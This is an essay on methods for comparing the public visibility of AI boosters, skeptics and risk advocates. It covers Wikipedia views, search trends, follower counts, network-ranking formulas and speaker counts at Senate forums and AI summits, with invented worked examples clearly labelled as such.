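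Bot traffic has already distorted the figures. Wikipedia's traffic seemed to rise sharply in May and June 2025, but heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation blamed bots for much of the increase after improving its bot detection. GlyphSignal's *Weekly People Analysis* credits Altman's article with 2,597,338 views over five days that June. It gives no cause, and the number is suspiciously high for an ordinary week. The share of those views that came from mobile devices needs to be checked before the number is used. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) excluded any page that got less than 5 percent or more than 95 percent of its views on mobile devices, because such a split suggests bots.

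Real people can inflate a count too. Seets and colleagues also excluded the Wikipedia article on Cleopatra because Google's voice assistant had suggested her as an example of what to ask. Human views of Wikipedia in 2025 were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024, which the Wikimedia Foundation links to chatbots and AI summaries in search results. A person whose views fell by 8 percent that year therefore kept pace with the rest of the site.

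### Ordinary weeks and peak weeks

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned within days. His English Wikipedia article had 1,135,940 views in the week of November 19–25, the eighth most on the site (Igordebraga, Ollieisanerd and colleagues, 2023, *And it's hard to watch some cricket, in the cold November Rain*). The article was outside the top ten the following week, when the tenth-place article had 695,191 views, so its views must have fallen by at least 39 percent.

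Wolfram's *Most Viewed People on Wikipedia in 2025* (2026) found such peaks in almost every article it charted, and noted that they make it hard to see how many people visit on an ordinary day. A single day's views can exceed all of an article's earlier views combined. The article on the American activist Charlie Kirk had 5.2 million views before he was killed in September 2025, and nearly 15 million on the day of his death.

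Published rankings like these can't show how the three camps compare, because they list only the most popular articles. Tenth place in Altman's peak week took more than a million views. The figures below are invented, to show how the choice between peak and ordinary weeks changes the order:

| Person | Views in seven successive weeks (thousands) | Peak | Median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, dismissed in week 4 | 8, 9, 8, 400, 60, 10, 9 | 400 | 9 | 504 |
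| Skeptic, no major event | 12, 11, 12, 13, 14, 12, 11 | 14 | 12 | 85 |
| Risk advocate, book out in week 2 | 5, 40, 20, 10, 7, 6, 6 | 40 | 7 | 94 |

The booster has by far the highest peak and 74 percent of all the views, while the skeptic has the lowest peak and the fewest views. But the skeptic has the most views in a typical week, as measured by the median (the middle value when the weeks are in order of size).

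The median is the better guide to lasting interest, but the risk advocate's book launch barely affects it, even though the launch probably did bring people to the argument. Altman's dismissal probably didn't, because someone who looks up a fired executive wants to know why he lost his job, and can find out without learning what he thinks about AI. The same is true of a lawsuit. But some of the speculation about Altman's dismissal concerned a supposed breakthrough called Q*, so a few readers may have come away thinking that AI was about to become much more powerful.

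Google Trends lists related searches, including the fastest-rising ones, which offer a partial check on why people are searching. If people who search for an executive also search for "fired" and "board", the spike is mostly about the executive's job. If they search for a book title or "extinction", more of them are following up an argument, whether or not it changes their minds. Wikipedia has no equivalent for single articles. It makes sense to report the median and the peak together, with a note on what happened in the peak week.

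### Searches for ideas

Researchers can also track an argument by measuring how often people search for its vocabulary. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023), an early attempt by the research group AI Impacts, used familiar subjects to give a sense of scale. Over ten years, worldwide searches about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, rose from the level of "digital scent technology" to roughly that of "colonization of the moon", about quadrupling in the last two years. Searches about AI in general went from the level of dinosaurs to that of birds.

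Stewart read these results off the graphs by eye and did no statistical analysis. The fourfold rise also spans January 2022, when a change in Google's sampling raised the figures, according to Djorno and colleagues, so part of the rise may be artificial. The comparison with the moon is more reliable, because the change presumably affected both searches. In either case, interest had grown quickly but was still very low.

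The popularity of the search term used as a benchmark can also change. Stewart found that Americans searched for ChatGPT about a third as often as for the word game Wordle, but Wordle searches had by then fallen to a third of their spring 2022 peak. Relative to that peak, ChatGPT searches were only about a ninth as frequent.

Later search figures for AI risk terms are harder to explain. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a question on the web forum LessWrong, reports that searches for both phrases jumped on June 5, 2025, stayed high, and fell back on August 2. One reply suggested that a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems caused the rise, but the consultation opened a day after the jump, and its length didn't fit the date of the fall. Public curiosity seldom stops overnight, so automated searches or a change in Google's data seem at least as likely.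 Companies checking their legal duties also search for "AI risk". A researcher who used the two phrases to measure the visibility of catastrophic-risk advocates would have recorded a two-month surge that may have had nothing to do with them.

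## Comparing followers, subscribers and network standing

Follower and subscriber counts should indicate which camp has a lasting audience, because people who follow an account or subscribe to a newsletter are asking to hear more, whereas someone may search for a name once and never think of it again. The counts are also easy to collect, since most social networks display them on profiles. But they only record how many accounts chose to follow or subscribe at some point, which can differ greatly from the number of people who now hear an argument.

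### What a follower count includes

Follower counts include automated accounts and the accounts of people who left the platform years ago. Digg, a site where readers vote on links, reopened in January 2026 and closed two months later because automated accounts had flooded it. The company admitted that it could no longer trust its votes and comments, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Follower counts are vulnerable to the same problem, and outsiders can't see how many fake accounts a platform has failed to remove.

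A researcher can estimate how many of an account's followers are active by sampling 200 at random and checking how many have posted or liked anything in the past three months. Suppose a booster has 400,000 followers, 55 percent of them active, and a skeptic has 250,000, 90 percent of them active. The booster then has about 220,000 active followers and the skeptic about 225,000. With samples of this size, the booster's figure could be off by about 28,000 either way and the skeptic's by about 10,000, so the two are roughly equal. The test misses people who read without posting or liking, so it is better for comparing accounts than for measuring anyone's true audience.

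Real followers may have followed someone for reasons unrelated to AI. Musk had a huge following for his cars and rockets long before he founded xAI. A person can also have followers while posting almost nothing. Mark Zuckerberg's X account had only two posts before July 2026, one in 2012 and one in 2023, according to Axios' *X's enduring gravitational pull* (2026). Huang published his first post on X that July, an open letter in favor of AI models that anyone can download and run. A comparison of X accounts in June would have missed him, although he was among the company heads who received the most news coverage.

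Counting only the followers gained in the weeks after a debate or a book launch avoids much of this problem, but rounding can hide small gains. YouTube shows only the first three digits of a large channel's subscriber count, so a channel listed at 1.23 million could gain 9,000 subscribers without a visible change.

### Posts that reach people who don't follow

X's main feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with others that its software selects, so an unknown person can quickly reach a large audience. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Five days later, the first post in his thread had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's similar announcement when he left OpenAI in May 2024 had reached 6 million views, and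 Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had reached about 1 million.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts, while Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) reported over 100 million views. Axios' wording is safer, because one person can add several views by returning to a post or seeing it again when a friend shares it. Axios also reported that X had 125 million daily users on mobile devices in January 2026. If 100 million different people had seen the post within two days, they would have equalled 80% of that number.

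paddo thinks Coxon's post spread because senior colleagues agreed with him in public, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. That is plausible, but the launch also had help. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts focused on AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. The size of the public's interest in AI had presumably grown since Leike's resignation, though only seven months separated Coxon's from Sharma's. X had also adjusted its software to favor accounts that follow each other and to serve more niche audiences. Three resignations are too few to separate these causes.

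To compare the camps, a researcher could use the median number of views on each person's last 50 posts as a measure of an ordinary post's reach, and report a thread like Coxon's separately. Searching YouTube for clips on other people's channels would also help. Hinton appears in many of the popular warnings in the 25,000-video study, and a speaker's own subscriber count doesn't measure the reach of clips that others upload.

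### Adding platforms together

Published audience figures often measure different things. In February 2026, *The Top AI Influencers on Twitter To Follow in 2026* (Kuperberg, 2026) credited Allie K. Miller, who advises companies on using AI, with over 1.5 million followers "across platforms". SuperX, a service that tracks accounts on X, lists about 6,000 followers for Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Miller's figure is about 250 times as large, but it covers several platforms, while his covers only X. To compare camps using such figures, a researcher would need Greenblatt's and Miller's counts for the same platform, and counts for Marcus, Bender and Zitron taken from their own profiles on the same day.

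Labels from such services need checking too. SuperX describes Greenblatt as a "data-driven skeptic", although he works on reducing the risk from AI systems that escape human control. A program that sorted profiles by the word "skeptic" would wrongly group him with the AI skeptics.

Adding up a writer's followers across platforms counts anyone who follows the writer on several platforms more than once. A writer might have 100,000 followers on X, 60,000 subscribers on Substack, 50,000 on YouTube and 40,000 followers on Bluesky, for a total of 250,000. If everyone in the three smaller audiences also follows the writer on X, the number of distinct people is 100,000. If half of each smaller audience does, and the remaining halves don't overlap, it is 175,000. It is safest to report such figures one platform at a time, or as a range from the largest single audience to the sum of all of them.

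Adding up the follower counts of everyone in a camp can count the same person more than once. Ten skeptics with 50,000 followers each could have anywhere from 50,000 to 500,000 distinct followers between them. On networks with public follower lists, a researcher can estimate the overlap by taking a random sample of one person's followers and checking how many also follow the others. If 60 percent of one skeptic's 50,000 followers also follow a second skeptic with an audience of the same size, the two have 70,000 distinct followers between them. Newsletter subscriber lists are private, so only the writers or the platform could do this for Substack.

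Some rankings combine platforms into a single score. Boissinot (2025), in *Top 200 AI Leaders on Social Media*, describes a ranking by his company, Favikon, that combines audience size with scores for authenticity, authority, mentions and connections. More than two-thirds of the 200 people are highly active on LinkedIn, which he takes to confirm that it is the leading platform for professional AI content. But he also notes that experts who post on only one platform may not make the list, which favors executives and business educators with a team to run several accounts over a skeptic who publishes only a newsletter. This preference makes sense for Favikon's purpose, since it sells this kind of information to brands looking for people to promote their products.

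### Free and paying subscribers

Uxcel's *best ai accounts to follow* calls Lenny Rachitsky's publication the largest paid product newsletter on Substack, "with more than a million subscribers". Substack totals normally include free sign-ups, and paying readers are usually a small minority, so a reader could easily mistake this figure for the number of people who pay.

The difference can reverse a comparison. Here are two invented writers who both charge $70 a year, the price of Zitron's newsletter:

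| | Free subscribers | Paying subscribers | Total | Yearly income before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 | $140,000 |
| Writer B | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | $280,000 |

Writer A has five times as many subscribers, and Writer B earns twice as much. Total subscribers is the better guide to how many inboxes a free essay reaches, while a paywalled essay reaches at most 2,000 of A's subscribers and 4,000 of B's. Paying is stronger evidence that someone values the writer, because a free signup takes only a click and Substack encourages new subscribers to add other newsletters at the same time. Both counts measure only deliveries, but figures from the writers, where available, could show how many people open each issue.

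### Giving some followers more weight

A follower count treats a bot and a Nobel laureate as equals. Network standing gives more weight to followers who have standing themselves. The best-known method is PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links between them. On a social network, follows take the place of links:

standing of an account = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × (sum of what each follower passes on)

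Here N is the number of accounts, d is usually 0.85, and each follower passes on its own standing divided by the number of accounts it follows. An account's standing is the share of time a reader would spend there if they moved at random from each account to one it follows, but 15 percent of the time jumped to any account at random. Because each account's standing depends on the standing of others, a computer can start with equal values and repeat the calculation until they stop changing.

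An account with a standing of 0.1 that follows 20 others contributes 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005 to each, before multiplying by d. One with a standing of 0.001 that follows 500 others contributes 0.000002. A single follow from the first contributes as much as 2,500 from the second. This weighting makes it much harder to buy a high rank with fake followers, since accounts without high-standing followers have almost no standing to pass on. It also gives a lot of influence over the rankings to people who follow very few accounts. SuperX showed Greenblatt following only four, so each would get a quarter of the standing he passed on.

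When Digg returned in 2026, it chose its sources of AI news by their connections on X instead of by readers' votes. It selected 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, and ranked Altman first. Such a ranking is a good guide to which people insiders follow, but it doesn't count the audience outside that network. A follow also doesn't mean agreement, because people follow their rivals too.

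### Matt Brooks's leaderboard

*AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, a November 2025 study by Matt Brooks and Niki Dupuis, describes a leaderboard of AI accounts on X that Brooks built. He hand-picked about 50 accounts that he considered focused on high-quality discussion of AI, then used data on whom accounts follow to expand the network and score its members with a method similar to PageRank. An AI model judged each account's relevance to AI by reading up to 1,000 of its recent posts. Brooks removed organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers.

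He then collected posts from the top 740 or so accounts, up to 1,000 from each and none from before March 2023. This produced 400,000 posts. An AI model summarized each person's views, and Brooks used the summaries to sort the accounts into five clusters:

| Cluster | Main view | Nearest camp |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI is 5 to 10 years away and dangerous, but good institutions and engineering can manage it | Risk advocates, with some boosters |
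| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default | Risk advocates |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | Ever more computing power leads to AGI | Boosters |
| Open Source Democratizers | Open models are safer than leaving AI to a few closed labs | Mostly boosters |
| Paradigm Skeptics | LLMs won't lead to AGI, and present harms deserve more attention | Capability skeptics and critics of present harms |

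"P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe. The last column matches the camps only approximately, and the Paradigm Skeptics are the hardest to fit. Their description covers researchers who want a different technical approach, such as Marcus, and people whose main concern is bias, labor or the environment. To find the skeptics' share of the discussion, a researcher would have to add up the standing of the accounts in each cluster, because being one of five clusters doesn't mean they have a fifth of the discussion.

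**The seeds affect who gets in.** A skeptic whose readers are mostly teachers or illustrators may be outside the seeds' social circle and never turn up. Some versions of PageRank have a second bias toward the seeds, because the random jumps always return to them. Imagine two groups of equal size whose members direct 90 percent of their follows to their own group. If s is the share of the seeds that come from group A, then A's share of all standing is:

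A = 0.15 × s + 0.85 × [0.9 × A + 0.1 × (1 − A)]

Group A gets 50 percent when half the seeds come from each group, 73 percent when all the seeds come from A, and 27 percent when none do, although the follows are identical in all three cases. Brooks doesn't specify which version he used, but his seeds decided where the search began in either version. The best check is to repeat the work with different seeds, ideally chosen by someone from another camp, and see whose standing changes.

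The 300,000-follower limit matters at least as much. Brooks wanted to map a specialist community and thought he would learn little about it from very popular accounts. But Altman, Musk and LeCun are all far above the limit, so it removes two of the most visible company heads and one of the most prominent critics of LLMs. Someone who grows from 290,000 followers to 310,000 also disappears from the list, which would look like a collapse to anyone tracking it from year to year.

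Because of the limit of 1,000 posts, the sample covers a shorter period for people who post more often. By November 2025, a person who had posted once a day since March 2023 would have had nearly all of those posts in the sample. Someone who posted 50 times a day would have had only the last 20 days, so a single news story could determine how the model summarized that person's views.

Brooks also listed the 30 AI-related websites that people linked to most often. OpenAI, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and Anthropic took the first three places, and several sites about AI risk made the list. The closest to a skeptic's site was Simon Willison's blog, in fourth place, which is mostly about how to use the models. The list draws on X and Substack, but also on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where catastrophic risk is a favorite subject. The links are therefore poor evidence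 of what the wider public reads.

### Whom AI leaders follow

In March 2026 the data service XHunt published a ranking with a simpler rule. It started with founders, chief scientists and product managers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and other leading labs, and ranked accounts by how many of these people followed them (Amelia and Denise, 2026, *Global AI Social Influence Top 100 Final List*). Each follow counts equally, no matter how many accounts that person follows.

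Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now teaches people about AI, came first. The people discussed in earlier sections fared very differently:

| Camp | In the top 100 | Not in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters | Altman (2nd), Hassabis (7th), Sacks (96th) | Andreessen, Huang |
| Boosters who are also risk advocates | Musk (8th), Amodei (40th) | |
| Other risk advocates | | Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Soares |
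| Capability skeptics | LeCun (3rd), also a booster | Marcus, Bender, Zitron |

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning test and has often argued that larger language models alone won't produce general intelligence, came 47th. He and LeCun show that the labs' leaders pay attention to some doubts about LLMs, at least when the doubters have built widely used AI tools or methods. Huang was absent because he had not yet posted on X.

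By the list's descriptions, about 40 of the 100 accounts belong to OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, or to their current or former staff. Colleagues follow each other, so a ranking that starts with lab staff will include many other lab staff. Amelia and Denise describe the starting group as the world's most critical AI decision-makers. Applying the same rule to newspaper editors or members of Congress would produce a different list, perhaps one that includes Marcus and Yudkowsky. Some of the biographies are also unreliable. One wrongly describes the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck as a Fields Medal winner.

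XHunt places LeCun third in a ranking designed to find whom the labs' leaders watch, while Brooks's follower limit excludes him from a ranking designed to map a specialist community. Neither ranking measures how many members of the public have come across his doubts about LLMs.

### The same debate on Bluesky and Truth Social

Each of these rankings covers only X. People in AI gather there, but they are a tiny part of its user base, and Axios notes that Meta's Threads had more daily mobile users in January 2026. Dupuis therefore looked at two smaller networks with about 2 million daily users each, Bluesky as a stand-in for the American left and Donald Trump's Truth Social for the right. According to *signal boost autumn 2025* (2025), both show posts in chronological order by default. A follower who opens either app soon after a post appears is likely to see it, while X's software may show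 other posts instead, so 10,000 followers can mean a different audience on each network.

Brooks and Dupuis downloaded about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, and kept those that discussed AI as a technology. They used GPT-5 to extract about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each network and judge how positive or negative each claim was. They reported that 64 percent of the claims on Bluesky were "very negative", compared with 15 percent on Truth Social.

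Two days after publication, the commenter Jonny Spicer noted that the chart seemed to contradict the text. As he read it, 64 percent of Bluesky's claims were *somewhat* negative and 15 percent were very negative, and Truth Social had the larger share of very negative claims. Dupuis called this a good point and described the work as exploratory and fairly low-effort, with poor data from Truth Social. He was much more confident that Bluesky had hardly any positive posts about AI, because he had struggled to find any even by hand. Neither he nor Brooks said whether the text or the chart was right.

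Whichever reading is right, at least 64 percent of Bluesky's claims were negative, and on Spicer's reading the total is 79 percent. But the mistake leaves it unclear which network had the fiercest hostility to AI, which was Bluesky according to the text and Truth Social according to the chart. The 64 and 15 percent figures are not a reliable comparison of the two networks until someone recalculates them from the data.

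What people said is more useful for comparing camps than how negative they were. Bluesky users mostly described AI as hype, "slop" or a bubble, and ridiculed concerns about AI safety. Some Truth Social users agreed that it was all hype, but others took superintelligence seriously. These findings need some caution because GPT-5 sometimes misread jokes and sarcasm, and cited posts as evidence for the opposite of what they meant. The comparison covered only topics that were popular on both networks, which left 3,460 of the 20,000 posts.

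The skeptics' argument seems to be common on Bluesky, yet Marcus, Bender and Zitron are all missing from XHunt's top 100. The reception of risk advocates also varies by platform. Dupuis saw people on Truth Social cite Yudkowsky and Soares in good faith, but on Bluesky he saw only hostility toward them. A count of mentions would show both men as visible on both networks and miss this difference.

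## Counting speaking invitations

An invitation to speak shows whom an organizer chose over others as worth hearing, which may have little to do with whom the public follows. Places are often scarce. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, expected only about 100 attendees and spoke of "very tough choices about invitations", as the technology site DIGIT reported. The audience can also be small and powerful. In September 2023, more than 65 US senators came to hear 22 guests at the first of the Senate's nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings organized by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

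### From a set of events to a count

The researcher should choose the set of events before looking at any names. Starting with conferences where they remember seeing Altman would overstate how often he speaks compared with other people. It is safer to use a rule that another person could apply, such as including every congressional hearing with "artificial intelligence" in its title in the year being studied, every official AI summit that year, the ten technology conferences with the highest attendance the year before, and the top twenty podcasts on a published chart.

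The next step is to collect complete speaker lists. Before the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Business Today (2026) listed 11 of the most prominent people expected, and all but Bill Gates held a senior post at a technology company. The Pioneer's *AI summit showcases inclusive vision* (2026) put the number of speakers at over 3,250, so those 11 made up about 0.3 percent. Programs can also change at the last minute. AI Magazine's *What's the Aim of the AI Impact Summit and Who's Attending?* (2026), published during the summit, described Gates as attending, but he withdrew hours before his keynote.

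Even an official list may serve a purpose other than recording every speaker. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 outside speakers, while *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) names 17 attendees. The two missing from the official page are a trade union's technology director and a specialist on Chinese science, so a count based on that page would include no union representative.

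For each speaker, the researcher records the camp, the employer, the type of slot and whether a sponsor paid for it. A keynote should count for more than a panel seat, and speaking time is a less arbitrary weight than a points system:

speaker's minutes = length of session ÷ number of speakers

A 30-minute keynote counts as 30 minutes of speaking time, and a seat on a 45-minute panel of five counts as nine, with the time divided equally. A skeptic who sits on three such panels has three times as many appearances as a booster who gives one keynote, but slightly less speaking time (27 minutes compared with 30).

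The formula assumes that speakers share the time equally, which they often don't. The fourth Senate forum had sixteen guests and lasted two hours, so an equal share would have been seven and a half minutes each. Several attendees told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, who runs the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of airtime. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, said there wasn't enough time for her to raise her hand again. If a recording exists, it is better to time the speakers.

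Speakers given equal time can also have very different audiences. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a panel at the India summit with Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and the journalist Karen Hao, which was held in a far-off room during the last session of the last day. Miller names only six senators, including the four hosts, at the eighth Senate forum, less than a tenth of the turnout at the first.

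Results for different kinds of event should be reported separately. If the India summit's 3,250 speakers were added to the 165 places at the Senate forums, the summit would make up 95 percent of the total.

### Refusals, costs and sponsors

A speaker list records only who appeared, so researchers can't tell from it who declined and who was never invited. If organizers invite ten skeptics, who accept half the time, and six promoters, who always accept, the list will show five skeptics and six promoters, even though the organizers invited more skeptics. The industry's critics may decline more often. Before the India summit, for example, the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in technology companies, asked whether groups like it should take part at all. Researchers can ask everyone on the roster how many invitations they received and turned down, though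 people may remember prestigious ones better.

Cost has a similar effect. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) reports that hotel rooms in Delhi reached $6,000 a night during the summit. A company can pay that for its chief executive more easily than a small nonprofit can for its director. Alanoca and Okolo also mention visas and the summit's overlap with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Speaking fees can counter the effect of cost, because an organizer with no budget may get only speakers whose employers want them on stage. The record should include who paid for travel, whether there was a fee, and whether the person spoke by video.

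Some speaking slots come from sponsoring or organizing an event rather than from an invitation. The official IndiaAI program let companies, nonprofits and others propose their own pre-summit events and offered official co-branding to those it selected. Gupta notes that chambers of commerce both sponsored the summit and helped shape its program. Sponsored sessions count as paid visibility when the program labels them. When it doesn't, the researcher can compare the sponsors with the speakers' employers and report a range for the number of speakers chosen freely. If 12 of 40 speakers work for sponsors, the organizers freely chose between 28 and 40 of them.

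The parties propose witnesses for congressional hearings. The U.S. House of Representatives record of one hearing in the 2023–24 session lists Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher then at Harvard, as the "Minority Witness", meaning that the party with fewer seats proposed her. Her appearance is therefore weak evidence of whom the committee's majority wanted to hear.

Invited speakers may also not be free to say what they planned. Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, was a keynote speaker at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025. Two hours before her talk, organizers asked her to cut slides, including references to Gaza and Israel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI for good, with caveats* (2025), which is based partly on her account, adds that they objected to a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data.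 In a reply printed with a shortened version of Birhane's article, the organizers said that all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints. Because she did speak, a count of invitations would record a full keynote by a critic of the industry and miss the requested cuts.

### Senate hearings and forums

No published count appears to cover all three camps on any of these platforms. The existing ones sort people by employer.

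Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach counts 21 witnesses in total but also describes industry as ten of sixteen participants, which is hard to reconcile. The first five hearings had 17 witnesses. In the appendix, Leach labels eight of them as technology industry and two more, Marcus and Bengio, as both academia and industry. Leach probably reached ten by including those two. The industry total would then include Marcus, the best-known capability skeptic, and Bengio, a prominent risk advocate.

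The witnesses' employers also don't show how the camps were distributed. All three witnesses at the second hearing, Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, warn of catastrophe. Marcus was the only prominent capability skeptic at the first five hearings. We can't generalize from these numbers to Congress as a whole, because the guest list can change with the topic or chair. In March 2026 a different Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help" with industry witnesses, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026).

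The Insight Forums had many more guests. Fortune (2023) gives a total of 165, which matches the sum of Miller's figures for the nine sessions. Two people attended twice, so there were 163 individual guests. Of the 108 attendees at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 from academia.

Industry had its strongest presence at the first forum, when most senators were watching. About 60 percent of the guests, or roughly 13 of 22, were public figures from well-known technology companies. If Miller's 44 includes all 13, industry had about 31 of the 86 places at the next five forums, or 36 percent. The ninth forum, on national security, was again made up largely of technology and defense companies, with two civil liberties groups and one union also attending.

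### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list for Bletchley Park has 46 organizations from academia and civil society and 40 from industry. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted the same 40 and found that half were headquartered in the United States. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list has 9 organizations from academia and civil society and 18 from industry. Industry's share of these organizations rose from 47 to 67 percent, although the number of industry organizations fell by more than half.

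Part of the change comes from reclassification. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research center, appears with academia and civil society in the first list and among the companies in the second. If its category hadn't changed, industry's share in Seoul would have been 63 percent. Both lists name only organizations, so they don't show how many people each organization sent or who spoke.

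The categories also don't match the camps. The industry list for Bletchley includes Conjecture, whose founder warns of extinction, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The other list includes both the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction, and the AI Now Institute, which is more concerned with corporate power.

The later summits were much larger, and counts of them are less detailed. Alanoca and Okolo report that over 1,000 people attended the Paris summit in 2025 and 600,000 attended the Delhi summit in 2026, which was open to the public. Gupta, who runs a digital rights group that often criticizes the Indian government, examined 793 public events connected with the Delhi summit. Government bodies helped organize about 40 percent, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 percent. These figures cover organizers rather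 than speakers, and an organizer can invite people who disagree with it.

Civil society groups had their own sessions in Delhi. But according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, they could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. A count of sessions would therefore show wide participation, but not how little of it took place in front of heads of state.

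### Conferences and podcasts

The most useful count for a large technology conference covers AI for Good. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, used the event's website to classify the 82 speakers on its main stage. She found 37 from industry, 5 from academia and 3 from civil society. The other 37 belonged to none of these groups, so industry supplied just under half of all the speakers but more than four-fifths of those in the three groups. Birhane was in dispute with the organizers when she published this, though anyone can check her count against the program. The ITU, the UN agency behind the event, listed Bengio, a leading risk advocate, and LeCun, a leading critic of LLMs, among its headline speakers, both by video. Birhane's categories can't show these differences in speakers' views.

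| Event | Unit | Total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate "Oversight of AI" hearings, first five, 2023–24 | Witnesses | 17 | 47% or 59% |
| Senate AI Insight Forums, first six, 2023 | Places | 108 | 41% |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Organizations, excluding governments and multilateral bodies | 86 | 47% |
| Seoul, 2024 | Organizations, excluding governments and multilateral bodies | 27 | 67% |
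| AI for Good, 2025 | Main-stage speakers | 82 | 45% |
| India, 2026 | Public events, by organizer | 793 | 35% |

Commercial business conferences are harder to study than UN events because sponsors often buy a place on the program, and not every organizer labels those sessions. Researchers who don't mark sponsored places in their counts would mistake some of the industry promoters' advertising for the organizers' own choice of speakers.

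Podcast invitations are easier to count, since most podcasts keep a public archive with the guest's name in each title. The study of Lex Fridman's interviews described earlier counted guests' conclusions about AI, not invitations by camp. A researcher could count invitations by taking every episode from a fixed year and noting each guest, the length of the interview and how much of it concerned AI. The time spent on AI matters because guests like Musk may spend most of an interview on rockets. Length matters because a three-hour interview gives one guest as much time as 20 seats on the 45-minute panels above, with no other panelists to disagree.

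### One forum, three results

The Senate's eighth forum, on December 6, 2023, is a good small example because it covered "doomsday scenarios" and Miller published all 17 names. Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, who heads the research nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, are risk advocates. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng, who runs an AI investment fund, are boosters.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Mądry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, are the hard cases. Both worked for companies racing to build powerful AI, and both had jobs that involved its dangers. A full study would need a dated public warning from each. Supposing it found them, the result would depend on how the coder treats company staff:

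| Kaplan and Mądry coded as | Boosters | Risk advocates | Capability skeptics | No clear camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Risk advocates | 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Reclassifying two people turns a narrow lead for the boosters into a large one for the risk advocates. The ten people without a clear camp include the heads of a robot maker and a voice security company. If every company head counted as a booster, the first row would become 6 boosters to 3 risk advocates, and the second 4 to 5.

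The count of skeptics is zero in every row. The closest to a skeptic was Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who compared the chance of an AI catastrophe with that of physicists accidentally creating a black hole. But Omaar was doubting the danger, as many boosters do. Elsewhere, the Senate did hear doubts about the technology itself. Arvind Narayanan, a guest at the fourth forum, told Miller that some types of AI "don't even work". The count for one event therefore can't show whether the whole series left skeptics out.

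### Would equal numbers be fair?

Organizers often have good reasons not to correct a lopsided list by giving each camp the same number of places. Some choose people for the office they hold. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that leading AI companies need a place at the summits because they build the technology, and note that these companies made safety commitments at earlier summits. Two of the 30 authors work at Google DeepMind, but the argument is sound regardless, because no professor can make commitments on OpenAI's behalf. It justifies giving companies some seats but doesn't establish how many.

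Other organizers choose speakers by expertise. Equal numbers of climate scientists and contrarians, for example, would badly misrepresent what is known about the climate. This objection to equal numbers is weaker for AI, because researchers have no comparable consensus on how powerful it will become. Still, a fixed quota would keep giving a camp a third of the places even after its predictions had failed.

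Conferences and podcasts also need to attract an audience, so they favor people who are already famous, and each appearance makes those people more famous. A count of these invitations therefore partly measures earlier visibility.

Russell objected to the eighth forum on different grounds. He said that many of the guests who put the probability of doom at zero had a financial interest in AI, and he was a little surprised that senators had invited such people to a discussion of extreme risk. Disclosing financial interests seems better than excluding everyone who has them, which would also have removed Kaplan and Mądry, who knew most about what their companies were building.

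Dividing all the speaking invitations equally among the three camps would leave none for anyone else. Five of the 15 guests at the Senate's forum on the workforce came from unions, and their knowledge of hospitals and hotels doesn't depend on how powerful AI will become.

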